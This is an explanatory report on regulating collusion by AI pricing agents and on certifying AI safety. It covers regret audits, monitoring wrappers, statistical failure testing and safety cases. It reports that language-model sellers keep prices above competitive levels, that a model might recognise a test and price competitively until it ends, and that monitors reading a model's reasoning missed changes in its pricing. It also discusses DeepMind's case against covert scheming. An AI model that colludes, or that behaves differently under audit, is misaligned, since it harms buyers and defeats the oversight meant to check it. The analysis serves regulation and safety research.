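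Keppo and colleagues found that high prices depend on which sellers are competing. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told some sellers ("patient" ones) to care about long-run profit and others to care only about immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
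| Two models, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Whether models keep prices high also depends on how a firm connects them to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Models could keep prices high when they saw the full price history and set one price each period, but they moved toward the competitive price when they worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors can't rely on examining only the model and its instructions.

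Telling a model not to collude may not help. *Position* (2026), a conference paper by researchers at Mila, IBM and elsewhere, reports that a small DeepSeek model charged an average of 1.67 when told to maximize profit and 1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. The sellers' profits fell, so the instruction seems to have made them worse at pricing rather than more competitive. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

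### Harrington's forbidden set

Harrington proposed a ban before most of this evidence existed. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Courts look for communication because they can't see a manager's strategy, but an examiner can in principle observe a program's strategy by reading the code or running it. Harrington therefore proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal per se, whether or not anyone agreed to use them.

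Someone would first have to decide which algorithms to forbid. Harrington outlines a research program with three steps:

1. Run many learning algorithms in simulated markets, and record which ones end up with competitive prices and which with higher ones.
2. Compare the resulting pricing rules, looking for properties that appear when prices are high and are absent when prices are competitive.
3. Run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer without distorting competitive ones.

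In a toy market with two firms and two prices, forbidding any pricing rule that bases today's price on the rival's past prices would be enough to prevent collusion. Harrington does not recommend this ban for real markets, where a bookseller, for example, has good reasons to watch what competitors charge.

The authority would then have to prove that a particular program belongs to the forbidden set. For Q-learning, an examiner can read the pricing rule from the table of scores. For a more complex program, the examiner would feed in market conditions and record the resulting prices. If the bookseller's program responds to a rival's price cut with several weeks of very low prices, but keeps its own price high when the rival's is high, that would be evidence of a reward and punishment scheme. A firm could run the same test regularly so that its managers would know whether they were complying.

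Harrington doubts that the Sherman Act could support such a ban. He suggests section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act instead, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and is broader.

The ban would also need to affect the programs' goals. Garra (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using sellers run by another DeepSeek model. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits, an idea inspired by Harrington's work, brought prices close to that level. Adding a new competitor that priced at random lowered prices even more, so a ban isn't necessarily the strongest remedy.

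### How wide to make the ban

A wider forbidden set covers more colluding programs but also more competitive ones. Suppose firms use 1,000 pricing programs, of which 100 sustain collusion and 900 are competitive. A narrow set covers 40 colluding programs and 9 competitive ones, while a broad set covers 90 and 135. Broadening the ban avoids 50 false negatives but adds 126 false positives, so it is worthwhile only if a colluding program does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a competitive one does good.

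Harrington compares possible sets by their likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the ban covers a colluding program divided by the chance that it covers a competitive one. The ratio is 40 for the narrow set (40 percent divided by 1 percent) and 6 for the broad one. A higher ratio is better, but he warns against simply choosing the set with the highest ratio, because a very small set could have a high ratio and still miss most collusion.

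If no set has a high ratio, the proposal fails. Harrington is fairly optimistic, because the benefits of pricing software come from estimating demand, adjusting quickly to changes and tailoring prices to customers. None of these requires influencing what rivals charge later. Price experiments and personalized prices may even make collusion harder, because rivals can't easily tell what a firm is charging.

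The difficult cases are algorithms that react quickly to rivals' prices. Instant price matching can keep prices high, as it did for the gas stations, but banning it would also stop a lot of ordinary competition. Harrington accepts that researchers need to study these questions before anyone can decide which algorithms to forbid, and would allow a rule-of-reason version of the ban if collusive and competitive algorithms turn out to share properties.

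### Can an examiner prove a breach?

Nobody can read a pricing rule directly from a large neural network, so Harrington proposes running the program on test inputs, which works even if the examiner doesn't understand the code. To narrow the enormous number of possible inputs, he suggests holding cost and demand fixed at representative values and changing only the rivals' prices. The program may also have changed since the period under investigation, but he argues that its reaction to rivals may be fairly stable even if it keeps adjusting other things.

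These answers are reasonable for a program that prices the same way against any rival, but many of the simulated sellers did not. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with partners from other training runs, about 80 percent of the price increase disappeared. An examiner who tested a bookseller's program against a standard rival might see competitive prices and clear it, even though it keeps prices high against its usual competitor. The examiner would need to test both firms' programs together, connected to the market as they are when they set real prices.

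Reading a language model's written reasoning is no substitute for such tests. *Position* altered a model's internal calculations to make its pricing either almost competitive or strongly collusive. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent, however the pricing changed. Six other models' assessments of the reasoning did not track the change either.

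Examining a pricing algorithm could expose trade secrets, a risk Harrington does not discuss. Using test inputs reduces this risk because the examiner doesn't need a copy of the code, but the outputs still reveal how the firm sets prices. A court could limit who sees them.

He also does not discuss programs that behave differently when tested, a danger that Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, illustrate with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. *Position* raises the same concern about language models, which might recognize a test and price competitively until it ends. An examiner could compare the test results with the prices the program set in the market under similar conditions. That would expose a crude trick, but market conditions rarely repeat exactly.

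### Tests that competitive firms pass

An authority can avoid some of these problems by examining what firms did in the market. Chassang and Ortner describe "safe tests", which they developed with several co-authors. A firm passes a safe test if any plausible competitive explanation fits its behavior. The probability that a competing firm passes approaches 1 as the authority collects more data. The test therefore produces very few false positives, but it misses any collusion that could pass for competition.

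They define a competitive firm as one whose price maximizes its current profit, given what its rivals are doing. Suppose a construction company wins hundreds of road contracts by bidding $100,000, and the next-lowest bid is never below $105,000. It could have bid $102,000, won the same contracts and earned $2,000 more on each, whatever its costs. One such gap could be luck, but a competitive firm would not keep giving up that money. Members of a cartel might, if they had agreed to leave a gap so that the chosen company was sure to win.

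Cartels can adapt to a test once they know about it, and a badly designed test can help them. If unusual prices trigger an investigation, members may be able to use the threat of one to deter others from defecting. Ortner and co-authors showed that safe tests don't create new ways to sustain a cartel. A firm that leaves the cartel and competes can expect to pass, so the other members can't use the test to threaten it. Safe tests also don't harm competitive industries.

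Cartels could survive despite this result, because their members can choose prices that a competitive firm might have charged. Prices may also be high without any rewards or punishments. For example, if comparing shops takes effort, every shop may find it most profitable to charge the monopoly price, and all of them would pass.

The safety guarantee depends on the definition of competition. A new manufacturer may have good reason to sacrifice current profit by selling below cost for a year, because its workers get faster with practice. Firms also make mistakes and misjudge their rivals. Chassang and Ortner therefore treat a failed test as evidence that a firm isn't competing in the defined sense, not as proof of collusion. They expect such evidence to help plaintiffs meet the *Twombly* pleading standard and reach discovery, but note that plaintiffs seldom win on statistics alone.

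With safe tests, the authority doesn't need to read the pricing software's code or stage a separate test that the software could recognize. Safe tests might also catch high prices that aren't sustained by punishment. Each Q-learning seller charging well above the competitive price could have raised its current profit by charging less, and the test doesn't depend on why it didn't. Hartline and colleagues' regret-based audits use a similar idea.

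But a high price is suspicious only if the seller's costs are low enough. If a bookseller charges $20 for a book, the authority needs to know whether the bookseller paid $8 or $17 for it before it can say that a lower price would have been more profitable. Under a prohibition, the authority has to obtain those figures from the bookseller and show that they are right.

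## Requiring a pricing algorithm to prove that it competes

Under a certification design, the bookseller itself would have to produce the evidence. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind, a statistical audit of each seller's prices and sales. Hartline and colleagues revised the audit in 2025. Neither version requires the regulator to read the software's code or find evidence that sellers communicated.

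### Defining competition instead of collusion

Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a seller that commits to a high price because its rivals will then profit from charging fairly high prices too. Every seller earns more, but it isn't clear that anyone has colluded. The seller's records would look the same if it had picked the high price out of ignorance.

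Competing is easier to define than colluding. As in safe tests, a seller competes if its price is close to the best response to the market, including its rivals' current prices. Colluding sellers don't meet this definition, because they keep their prices above the level that would earn each of them the most, given what the others charge. A seller that is merely bad at pricing doesn't meet it either, and the test can't distinguish that seller from a colluding one.

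A seller can satisfy the definition whatever its rivals do. Sellers may also raise prices at the same time for a good reason. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid the hotels from all charging more then.

This approach offers an answer to Breyer's question of how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. For each round, the auditor takes the rivals' prices as given and asks whether the seller could have earned more. The two gas stations that kept their prices high would fail, because either could have earned more for a day by cutting its price. The audit would therefore catch tacit collusion, which the Sherman Act allows. A station could still match a rival's price cut, since the rival's new price is part of the market it has to respond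 to.

### Calibrated regret

The audit measures how far a seller is from its best response by its calibrated regret. Suppose a hotel charges $200 on weekdays and $120 on weekends. The auditor works out what the hotel would have earned if it had charged $180 every time it charged $200, then tries $190, $210 and so on, and keeps the best replacement. The auditor does the same for $120, adds up the gains and divides by the number of nights. In symbols:

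Calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of supplying one unit, and xₜ(p) is the amount the seller would have sold in round t at price p. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, such as $180 for $200. The first product is the profit at the replacement price and the second is the actual profit.

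Charging two prices shows that the hotel can distinguish two kinds of night. The auditor checks whether the hotel made good use of that knowledge, and the hotel doesn't have to explain why the prices differed.

Some known learning algorithms have calibrated regret that shrinks toward zero over time, however rivals behave. If every seller uses one, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more in a single round by replacing one of its usual prices with another. Sellers can't sustain high prices in this equilibrium by threatening to punish price cuts later.

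### A market with two sellers

The 2024 paper illustrates the idea with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, then buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both are priced above their value to the buyer. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they compete, and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they collude, which earns them more in total. The paper gives these prices; the other figures for this market, up to the simulation described later, are calculated from its model.

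Collusion raises the share of buyers who buy nothing from about 28 percent to 40 percent. We can check whether seller 1 is competing by holding seller 2's price at 0.66 and letting seller 1 charge a price p of at most 0.66. Buyers who value product 1 at more than p + 0.34 always choose it, because the gap between value and price for product 2 is at most 0.34. These buyers make up 0.66 − p of the total. Buyers with a smaller gap for product 1 who still choose it add about 0.282, so seller 1 sells to a share of about 0.942 − p.

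At 0.60, seller 1 therefore sells to 34.2 percent of buyers and earns 0.50 on each sale, or about 0.171 a round. Its best price is about 0.52, at which it would sell to 42.1 percent and earn about 0.177. Its regret is the difference, about 0.006 a round, and seller 2's is about 0.009. Both regrets are small because a seller's profit changes little when its price is near the best one, so an auditor needs precise estimates to detect this collusion.

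### How the audit works

The original audit has four steps:

1. In each round, the seller logs the probability with which its software would choose each possible price, the price it actually chose, and how much it sold.
2. The regulator estimates how much the seller would have sold at every other price.
3. The regulator calculates the seller's regret for every cost in a plausible range, and uses whichever cost gives the lowest regret.
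4. The regulator adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r, where r is the target level of regret.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody can observe sales at a price the seller didn't charge. The solution is to make the software choose prices partly at random. Suppose it charges $10 with a probability of one in five, and over 1,000 rounds it does so 200 times and makes 120 sales in those rounds. The auditor counts each of those sales as five and counts the other 800 rounds as zero. The total is 600, so the estimate is 0.6 sales a round at $10. The estimate is fair because chance decided which rounds had that price. If the seller had charged $10 only on quiet days, the records would understate how much it could have sold at that price on busy days.

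A program that has settled on one price produces no such data. The seller would have to let it pick a price at random in a small share of rounds. Hartline and colleagues prove that a good algorithm keeps most of its performance after this change. They also suggest using cryptography to show that the software drew its prices from the logged probabilities.

In the third step, the regulator gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs. The paper calls the result "plausible non-collusion" because at least one cost in the range would make the seller's prices look competitive.

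With a pass mark of 2r and enough data, the regulator can be 95 percent confident of passing a seller whose regret is r or less, and equally confident of failing one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. A seller in between could pass or fail. To be that confident of failing seller 1, whose regret is about 0.006, the regulator would have to set r at about 0.003.

### How much data a seller needs

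The paper calculates a number of rounds that is enough for the audit to be reliable:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

In this formula, k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest one, α is the chance of error, and π is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. Doubling the number of prices or halving the target regret raises the requirement at least fourfold.

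If a seller chooses among ten possible prices up to 1 and tries each with a probability of at least 1 in 500, the formula gives about 46 trillion rounds for a target regret of 0.003 and a 5 percent chance of error. A shop with one customer a second would need about 1.5 million years to complete them.

The formula covers the worst case, so much less data might give accurate estimates in practice. But the margin of error in the fourth step comes from the same mathematics. With a million rounds, the margin in this example is about 20. No seller can earn more than 1 a round, so every seller would fail, even a competitive one.

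Sellers could reduce the data requirement by experimenting more. Trying each of the ten prices with a probability of at least 1 in 100 reduces it by a factor of about 25. But in the two-seller market, those random prices would cost seller 1 about 0.007 a round, which is more regret than the collusion caused, so the seller would fail the audit because of its experiments. If the auditor tolerated ten times as much regret, the requirement would fall by a factor of 100, but the colluding sellers would pass.

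Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and say that it suits online markets with very frequent sales. They leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a compulsory audit would condemn many sellers whose software does compete, because they would have too little data to prove it.

### Passing by claiming a higher cost

A seller can make a high price look competitive by appearing to have a high cost. The table shows how seller 1's regret changes with the cost the regulator is willing to believe, when seller 1 charges 0.60 and its rival charges 0.66.

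| Assumed cost | Best price at that cost | Regret from charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0 |

A competitive seller with a cost of about 0.26 would charge exactly the collusive price, and no amount of data would change that. A seller may be able to pass with a much smaller exaggeration of its cost, since assuming a cost of 0.15 already halves the regret. The regulator therefore has to know the seller's cost quite accurately.

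This can happen even if nobody lies. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues simulated the same market with Q-learning programs, each with access to its true cost. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65. At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. But if the regulator considered costs of up to 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed the test.

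The paper classes its audit as a per se rule but recommends using the rule of reason to narrow the range of costs. The regulator would then investigate the actual cost of supplying the product in that market, perhaps by examining invoices or comparing similar firms. This brings back some of the expense and argument that a per se rule should avoid.

Costs may be easier to check when the seller uses a vendor's software. The software needs the seller's cost to set a profitable price, so the regulator could require the software to log the cost entered. A seller that entered a false cost to satisfy the regulator would also get worse price recommendations, unless it corrected them by hand.

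A seller can also pass by ignoring information. If a hotel knows which nights will be quiet but charges the same high price every night, its records won't show that it knew. The 2024 paper accepts this false negative, as well as the one about costs, because courts can't see what a human seller knows either.

### Why the best single price is not a good enough benchmark

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The shortfall is called external regret, or best-in-hindsight regret. Many learning algorithms keep it low, but a seller can do so and still collude.

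In the 2024 paper's example, seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its earnings, calculated from the model, are about 0.178 a round. The best single price would have earned about 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret and passes the simpler test.

It makes this profit partly by using its information well, which hides the collusion on its other sales. If it had kept the price of 0.30 but replaced each 0.66 with 0.52, it would have earned about 0.019 more per round. Calibrated regret includes this gain because it allows a different replacement for each price.

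The simpler test can fail even when sellers have no private information. Many learning programs almost always choose a price that would have earned close to the maximum if charged in every round so far. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which a rival can exploit such a program and keep both sellers' prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has any external regret in the long run.

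*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its simulations, two standard algorithms with low external regret settled at competitive prices, but it proves that low external regret is compatible with arbitrarily high collusive prices. A regulator might therefore be able to approve those two algorithms by name, but couldn't safely approve every seller just for having low external regret.

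### Prices that a seller never tries

The original audit required every seller to try every possible price, which many would rather not do. A shop may prefer $2.99 to $3.00, or know from experience that a certain price won't work. The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the seller's data.

To calculate it, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the next lower price it tried. Sales can't rise when the price rises, so this is the most the seller could have sold. If the seller never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

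The change works well for the shop because the auditor assumes that sales at $3.00 would have equaled sales at $2.99, which adds at most a cent of regret per sale. The shop still has to try some higher prices. Otherwise, the auditor would assume that the shop could have sold just as much at $5.

Some competitive sellers still can't pass. Suppose a ferry always charges $10 because its passengers would take the bridge if it charged $11. The $10 price is its best, but its records contain no evidence of what would happen at $11, so the auditor has to assume that every passenger would have paid the extra dollar.

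Hartline and colleagues prove that no better method can fix this. The ferry's data would be identical if its passengers were willing to pay $11, so an audit that certified the ferry would also have to certify one that was missing out on a dollar per passenger. Any audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret must therefore fail both. They accept this false positive because they think the seller is responsible for providing enough information. The ferry would have to charge $11 on a few randomly chosen trips to show that the higher price wouldn't earn it more.

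The audit also applies only to the period it covers. Suppose a seller's software secretly flips a coin to decide whether to collude, and it ends up competing. The seller passes, and the authors say it should. They prove that no audit using only the record of what an algorithm did can reliably measure the algorithm's regret across everything it might have done. A pass is therefore weak evidence about next year's prices, and sellers would have to be audited repeatedly.

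### Sellers who price badly

A seller with poor software can fail the test without colluding. Hartline and colleagues admit this but don't consider it a serious problem, because firms buy pricing software to make money and can easily find software that does.

That argument is weaker for sellers who charge too little. In the two-seller market, suppose seller 2 charges the competitive price of 0.55 and seller 1 charges 0.42 when its best price is 0.50. Seller 1's regret works out to about 0.006, the same as when it colluded at 0.60. It would fail the audit for charging too little, unless the regulator believed its cost was lower than it really is. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the regret that a seller could have reduced by cutting its prices. The authors don't propose this, and it would change what the test certifies.

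The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the period. This is reasonable for a company selling downloads, but a gas station's wholesale price may change every day. If the station charges more on days when fuel costs more, the auditor may mistake those prices for errors. Auditing short periods separately would help, but each period would contain less data.

The 2025 paper compares its audit with other ways of regulating pricing algorithms and sorts them by legal doctrine. The last column of the table adds what each would require of the seller.

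| Proposal | Doctrine | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban pricing algorithms outright | Per se | Stop using them |
| Require proof that the code meets a formal specification | Per se | Submit the proof |
| Have experts judge the code in the context of its market | Rule of reason | Hand over the code |
| Run a standard set of tests | Per se | Make the program available |
| Run tests designed for the particular market | Rule of reason | Make the program available |
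| Require a monitoring wrapper | Per se | Install the wrapper |
| Audit pricing data | Per se | Log prices, probabilities and sales |
| Audit pricing data and investigate costs | Rule of reason | Log the same data and justify its costs |

### A program that corrects the price

The monitoring wrapper in the table, proposed by Chassang and Ortner, is a second program that sits between the pricing software and the market. The pricing software recommends a price, and the wrapper determines whether to use it.

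The wrapper keeps a record of costs, recommendations, prices and profits. For each cost and price, it estimates how much more the firm would have earned by charging another fixed price, and how much more by following the software's recommendation. It then chooses prices so that all these differences, called regrets, shrink toward zero. Like the audit, it has to try other prices to find out what they would earn.

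Suppose the software keeps recommending 0.60 to seller 1 because it has learned that a price cut would start a price war. The wrapper would sometimes try 0.52, which earns more in that round, and would then charge 0.52 more often. If the software instead recommends high prices on busy days and low prices on quiet ones, and these recommendations earn more than any fixed price would, the wrapper will follow them most of the time.

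The wrapper prevents high prices instead of punishing the firm for them afterward, and the regulator doesn't have to approve or understand the software inside it. It also allows costs to change from day to day, which the audit doesn't. But it relies on the firm to enter its true costs, and the firm could enter false ones, just as it could report false costs to an auditor.

Chassang and Ortner note that their guarantees hold only in the long run, and that nobody has established how long that is in a realistic market. Like safe tests, the wrapper takes only current profit into account. A factory with a long backlog may sensibly raise its price to slow new orders, but the wrapper would push the price back down. Letting firms account for such long-term effects could create a loophole. For example, a manufacturer may have a good reason to protect its market share, but a policy of keeping prices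 high until its share falls is also a threat to start a price war if rivals undercut it.

### Who has to take the audit

A seller that doesn't compete can exploit one that does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which prices exceed the competitive level even though one of the two sellers has vanishing calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues reply that the other seller would fail their audit, and that prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers pass.

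This reply works only if both sellers have to take the audit. In a later paper, *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) suggest safe harbors for algorithms that pass statistical tests. If the safe harbor were voluntary, the competitive seller could get its certificate while the other skipped the audit and kept prices high. Tacit collusion is lawful, so the second seller would risk little by doing this. A safe harbor would still reassure competitive firms that worry about lawsuits, but it wouldn't necessarily lower prices.

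The main result of the 2026 paper concerns rules that try to stop algorithms from exchanging information. The paper proves that sellers can't always avoid exchanging it if their software learns well. In its simplest example, conditions change halfway through, and no single action would earn anything over the whole period. A learner with no calibrated regret earns at least 0.25 a round on average, because its choices come to reflect what is happening in the market. When the market consists of other learning programs, those choices carry information about the programs.

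The authors conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also ban good competitive software. Their proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in real markets. They direct the criticism at California's law, but that law is narrower than they suggest. It forbids common pricing algorithms only where there is an agreement or coercion. The criticism applies better to New York's ban on software that performs a "coordinating function".

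### Harm that an audit of one seller can miss

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for auction bidders to gain at the seller's expense while each bidder's own record looks normal. When bids vary randomly, the seller benefits from whichever is highest. If two bids are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3. If the two bids are always equal, it averages only 1/2, although each bidder's average bid is unchanged. Two firms could bid alike without communicating if they built their software on the same AI model.

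A regret audit may not catch this. Honest bidders in the study's simulations had some regret, meaning they could have gained by bidding differently, because their bids were noisy. Regret fell from 0.0193 when the bids were independent to 0.0047 when they were almost perfectly linked. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the linked ones. Xu and colleagues prove only part of this argument and leave the general claim as a conjecture.

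The practical danger is uncertain. In an experiment with 20 language models, bids from two copies of the same model had an average correlation of only 0.053 after the researchers accounted for the information available to both, and bids from different models had almost none. The researchers estimate that five linked bidders could take 4.6 to 10.6 percent of the seller's revenue, but they assume correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9, which come from bidders in a cryptocurrency auction who don't use language models.

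The study recommends counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect collusion in their bids. A regulator that audits posted prices could similarly record which model or vendor each seller uses. Hartline and colleagues (2026) also call for closer scrutiny of shared vendors, in addition to statistical tests of individual sellers.

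## Whether a general AI system can be shown to be safe

A pricing audit measures a single quantity, the profit a seller gave up. Most AI systems have no equivalent measure. A car's automatic braking system comes closest to having one, because testers can count how often it misses a pedestrian, though it must also avoid braking hard for a plastic bag. For a coding agent, which writes and runs software by itself, testers can check whether the finished program works, but they can't as easily tell whether the agent changed something it should have left alone. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

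*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares the main AI frameworks in Europe, China and the United States and finds that none states an acceptable risk as a number or explains how to check that a system meets it. It also cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in formatting. A chatbot that passes a safety test could therefore fail the same test with different punctuation.

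A developer that wants a certificate anyway could offer a mathematical proof, a statistical estimate or a structured argument.

### Mathematical proof

Formal verification proves that a system's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range, including inputs that testers would not think to try. Researchers have done this for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its neural networks take in a few numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speed of each. An engineer can write a condition such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise staying on course". A program called a solver then either proves that the network always meets the condition or finds an input for which it doesn't.

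The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, and in the worst case the solver has to consider every combination. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, while 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking them, but this gets harder in larger networks. One exact method that Levy and Perl describe took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and had not finished after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Newer tools may do better, but the networks behind chatbots are far larger.

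Someone also has to write the condition in mathematical terms, so faster solvers would not be enough. An engineer can define "close" as a distance in meters, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every image containing a pedestrian, and "harmful advice" is even harder to define. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program written by a coding agent meets its specification, but that proof doesn't cover what the agent will do next. A law that required a formal proof of safety from every AI developer would therefore ban nearly every modern system.

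### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate instead. A public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate and the range of inputs over which the system must stay within that rate. They compare this to setting a speed limit. An engineer can't calculate the right limit because it depends on how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel.

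The developer then tests the system against those numbers, without having to look inside the network. For a braking system, the developer takes a photo in which the system correctly detected a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, the developer records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rated highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would beat the correct one, even if none did in the test. The developer repeats this for many photos, averages the estimates and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

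The braking example uses aviation's limit for the most critical functions, one failure in a billion hours. It divides this limit among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often a car meets each. Suppose noise is always present, glare affects 5 percent of driving hours and scratches affect 1 percent. The authority could allow 0.5 failures per billion hours from noise, 6 per billion hours of glare and 20 per billion hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by exposure, these add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, or one failure per billion hours. Because scratches are rare, the system could fail 40 times as often per hour with a scratched lens as from noise.

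This example shows how a certificate could work, but Levy and Perl report no failure rate for a real braking system. The test also measures failures per altered image, while the limit is in failures per hour. To convert between them, the authority would need to know how many images the camera takes per hour and whether one misread image is enough to cause a crash.

They acknowledge other limits. The method depends on the bell curve, which often doesn't fit when the system is a language model and the alterations are typing errors. It covers random faults but not deliberate attacks. Random sampling can also miss a small group of inputs that cause a disaster, so the authority would certify an unsafe system.

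### How many clean tests are enough

A simpler method is to run the system many times and count the failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with that confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

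This test rejects many systems that are safe enough:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 30,000 trials with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

The authority would refuse a certificate 63 percent of the time to a system that fails only a third as often as the standard allows. It can reduce these wrongful refusals by requiring more trials and allowing one failure. Allowing at most one failure in about 47,000 trials gives the same 95 percent confidence and raises that system's chance of passing from 37 to 53 percent.

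A chatbot developer can afford to run 30,000 test conversations, but they have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking one question in 30,000 slightly different ways doesn't count as 30,000 trials. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a suicidal teenager, there is a 74 percent chance that a random sample of 30,000 includes none, so the developer would have to test those conversations separately. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could also meet the 1 in 10,000 standard and still fail 10,000 times a day.

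This method can't practically show that a system meets aviation's limit. Showing that failures occur no more than once in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 cars driving day and night about 34 years. Levy and Perl's certificate has the same problem because they calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results but gives a very conservative margin. For a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 quintillion photos. At a million photos a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years.

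To meet this limit, aircraft makers combine testing with a software standard that requires engineers to document and trace every stage of development, so reviewers can check the code against what it is supposed to do. A neural network has no code of that kind to check, because its behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results with other facts, such as who will have access to the system and how quickly someone can shut it down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue the most advanced training runs. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as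 those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's development and use into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in an isolated environment. When employees start using it for their work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to protect against misuse by a much larger group of users. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

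Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities. Outsiders have examined this safety case, which makes it easier to judge how much such an argument can prove.

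*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, but found that it had not defined "severe harm". They also could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also the tools connected to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

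The reviewers disputed the first step with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The examples are weaker than they look, because DeepMind's case was about deliberate harm, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause enormous damage.

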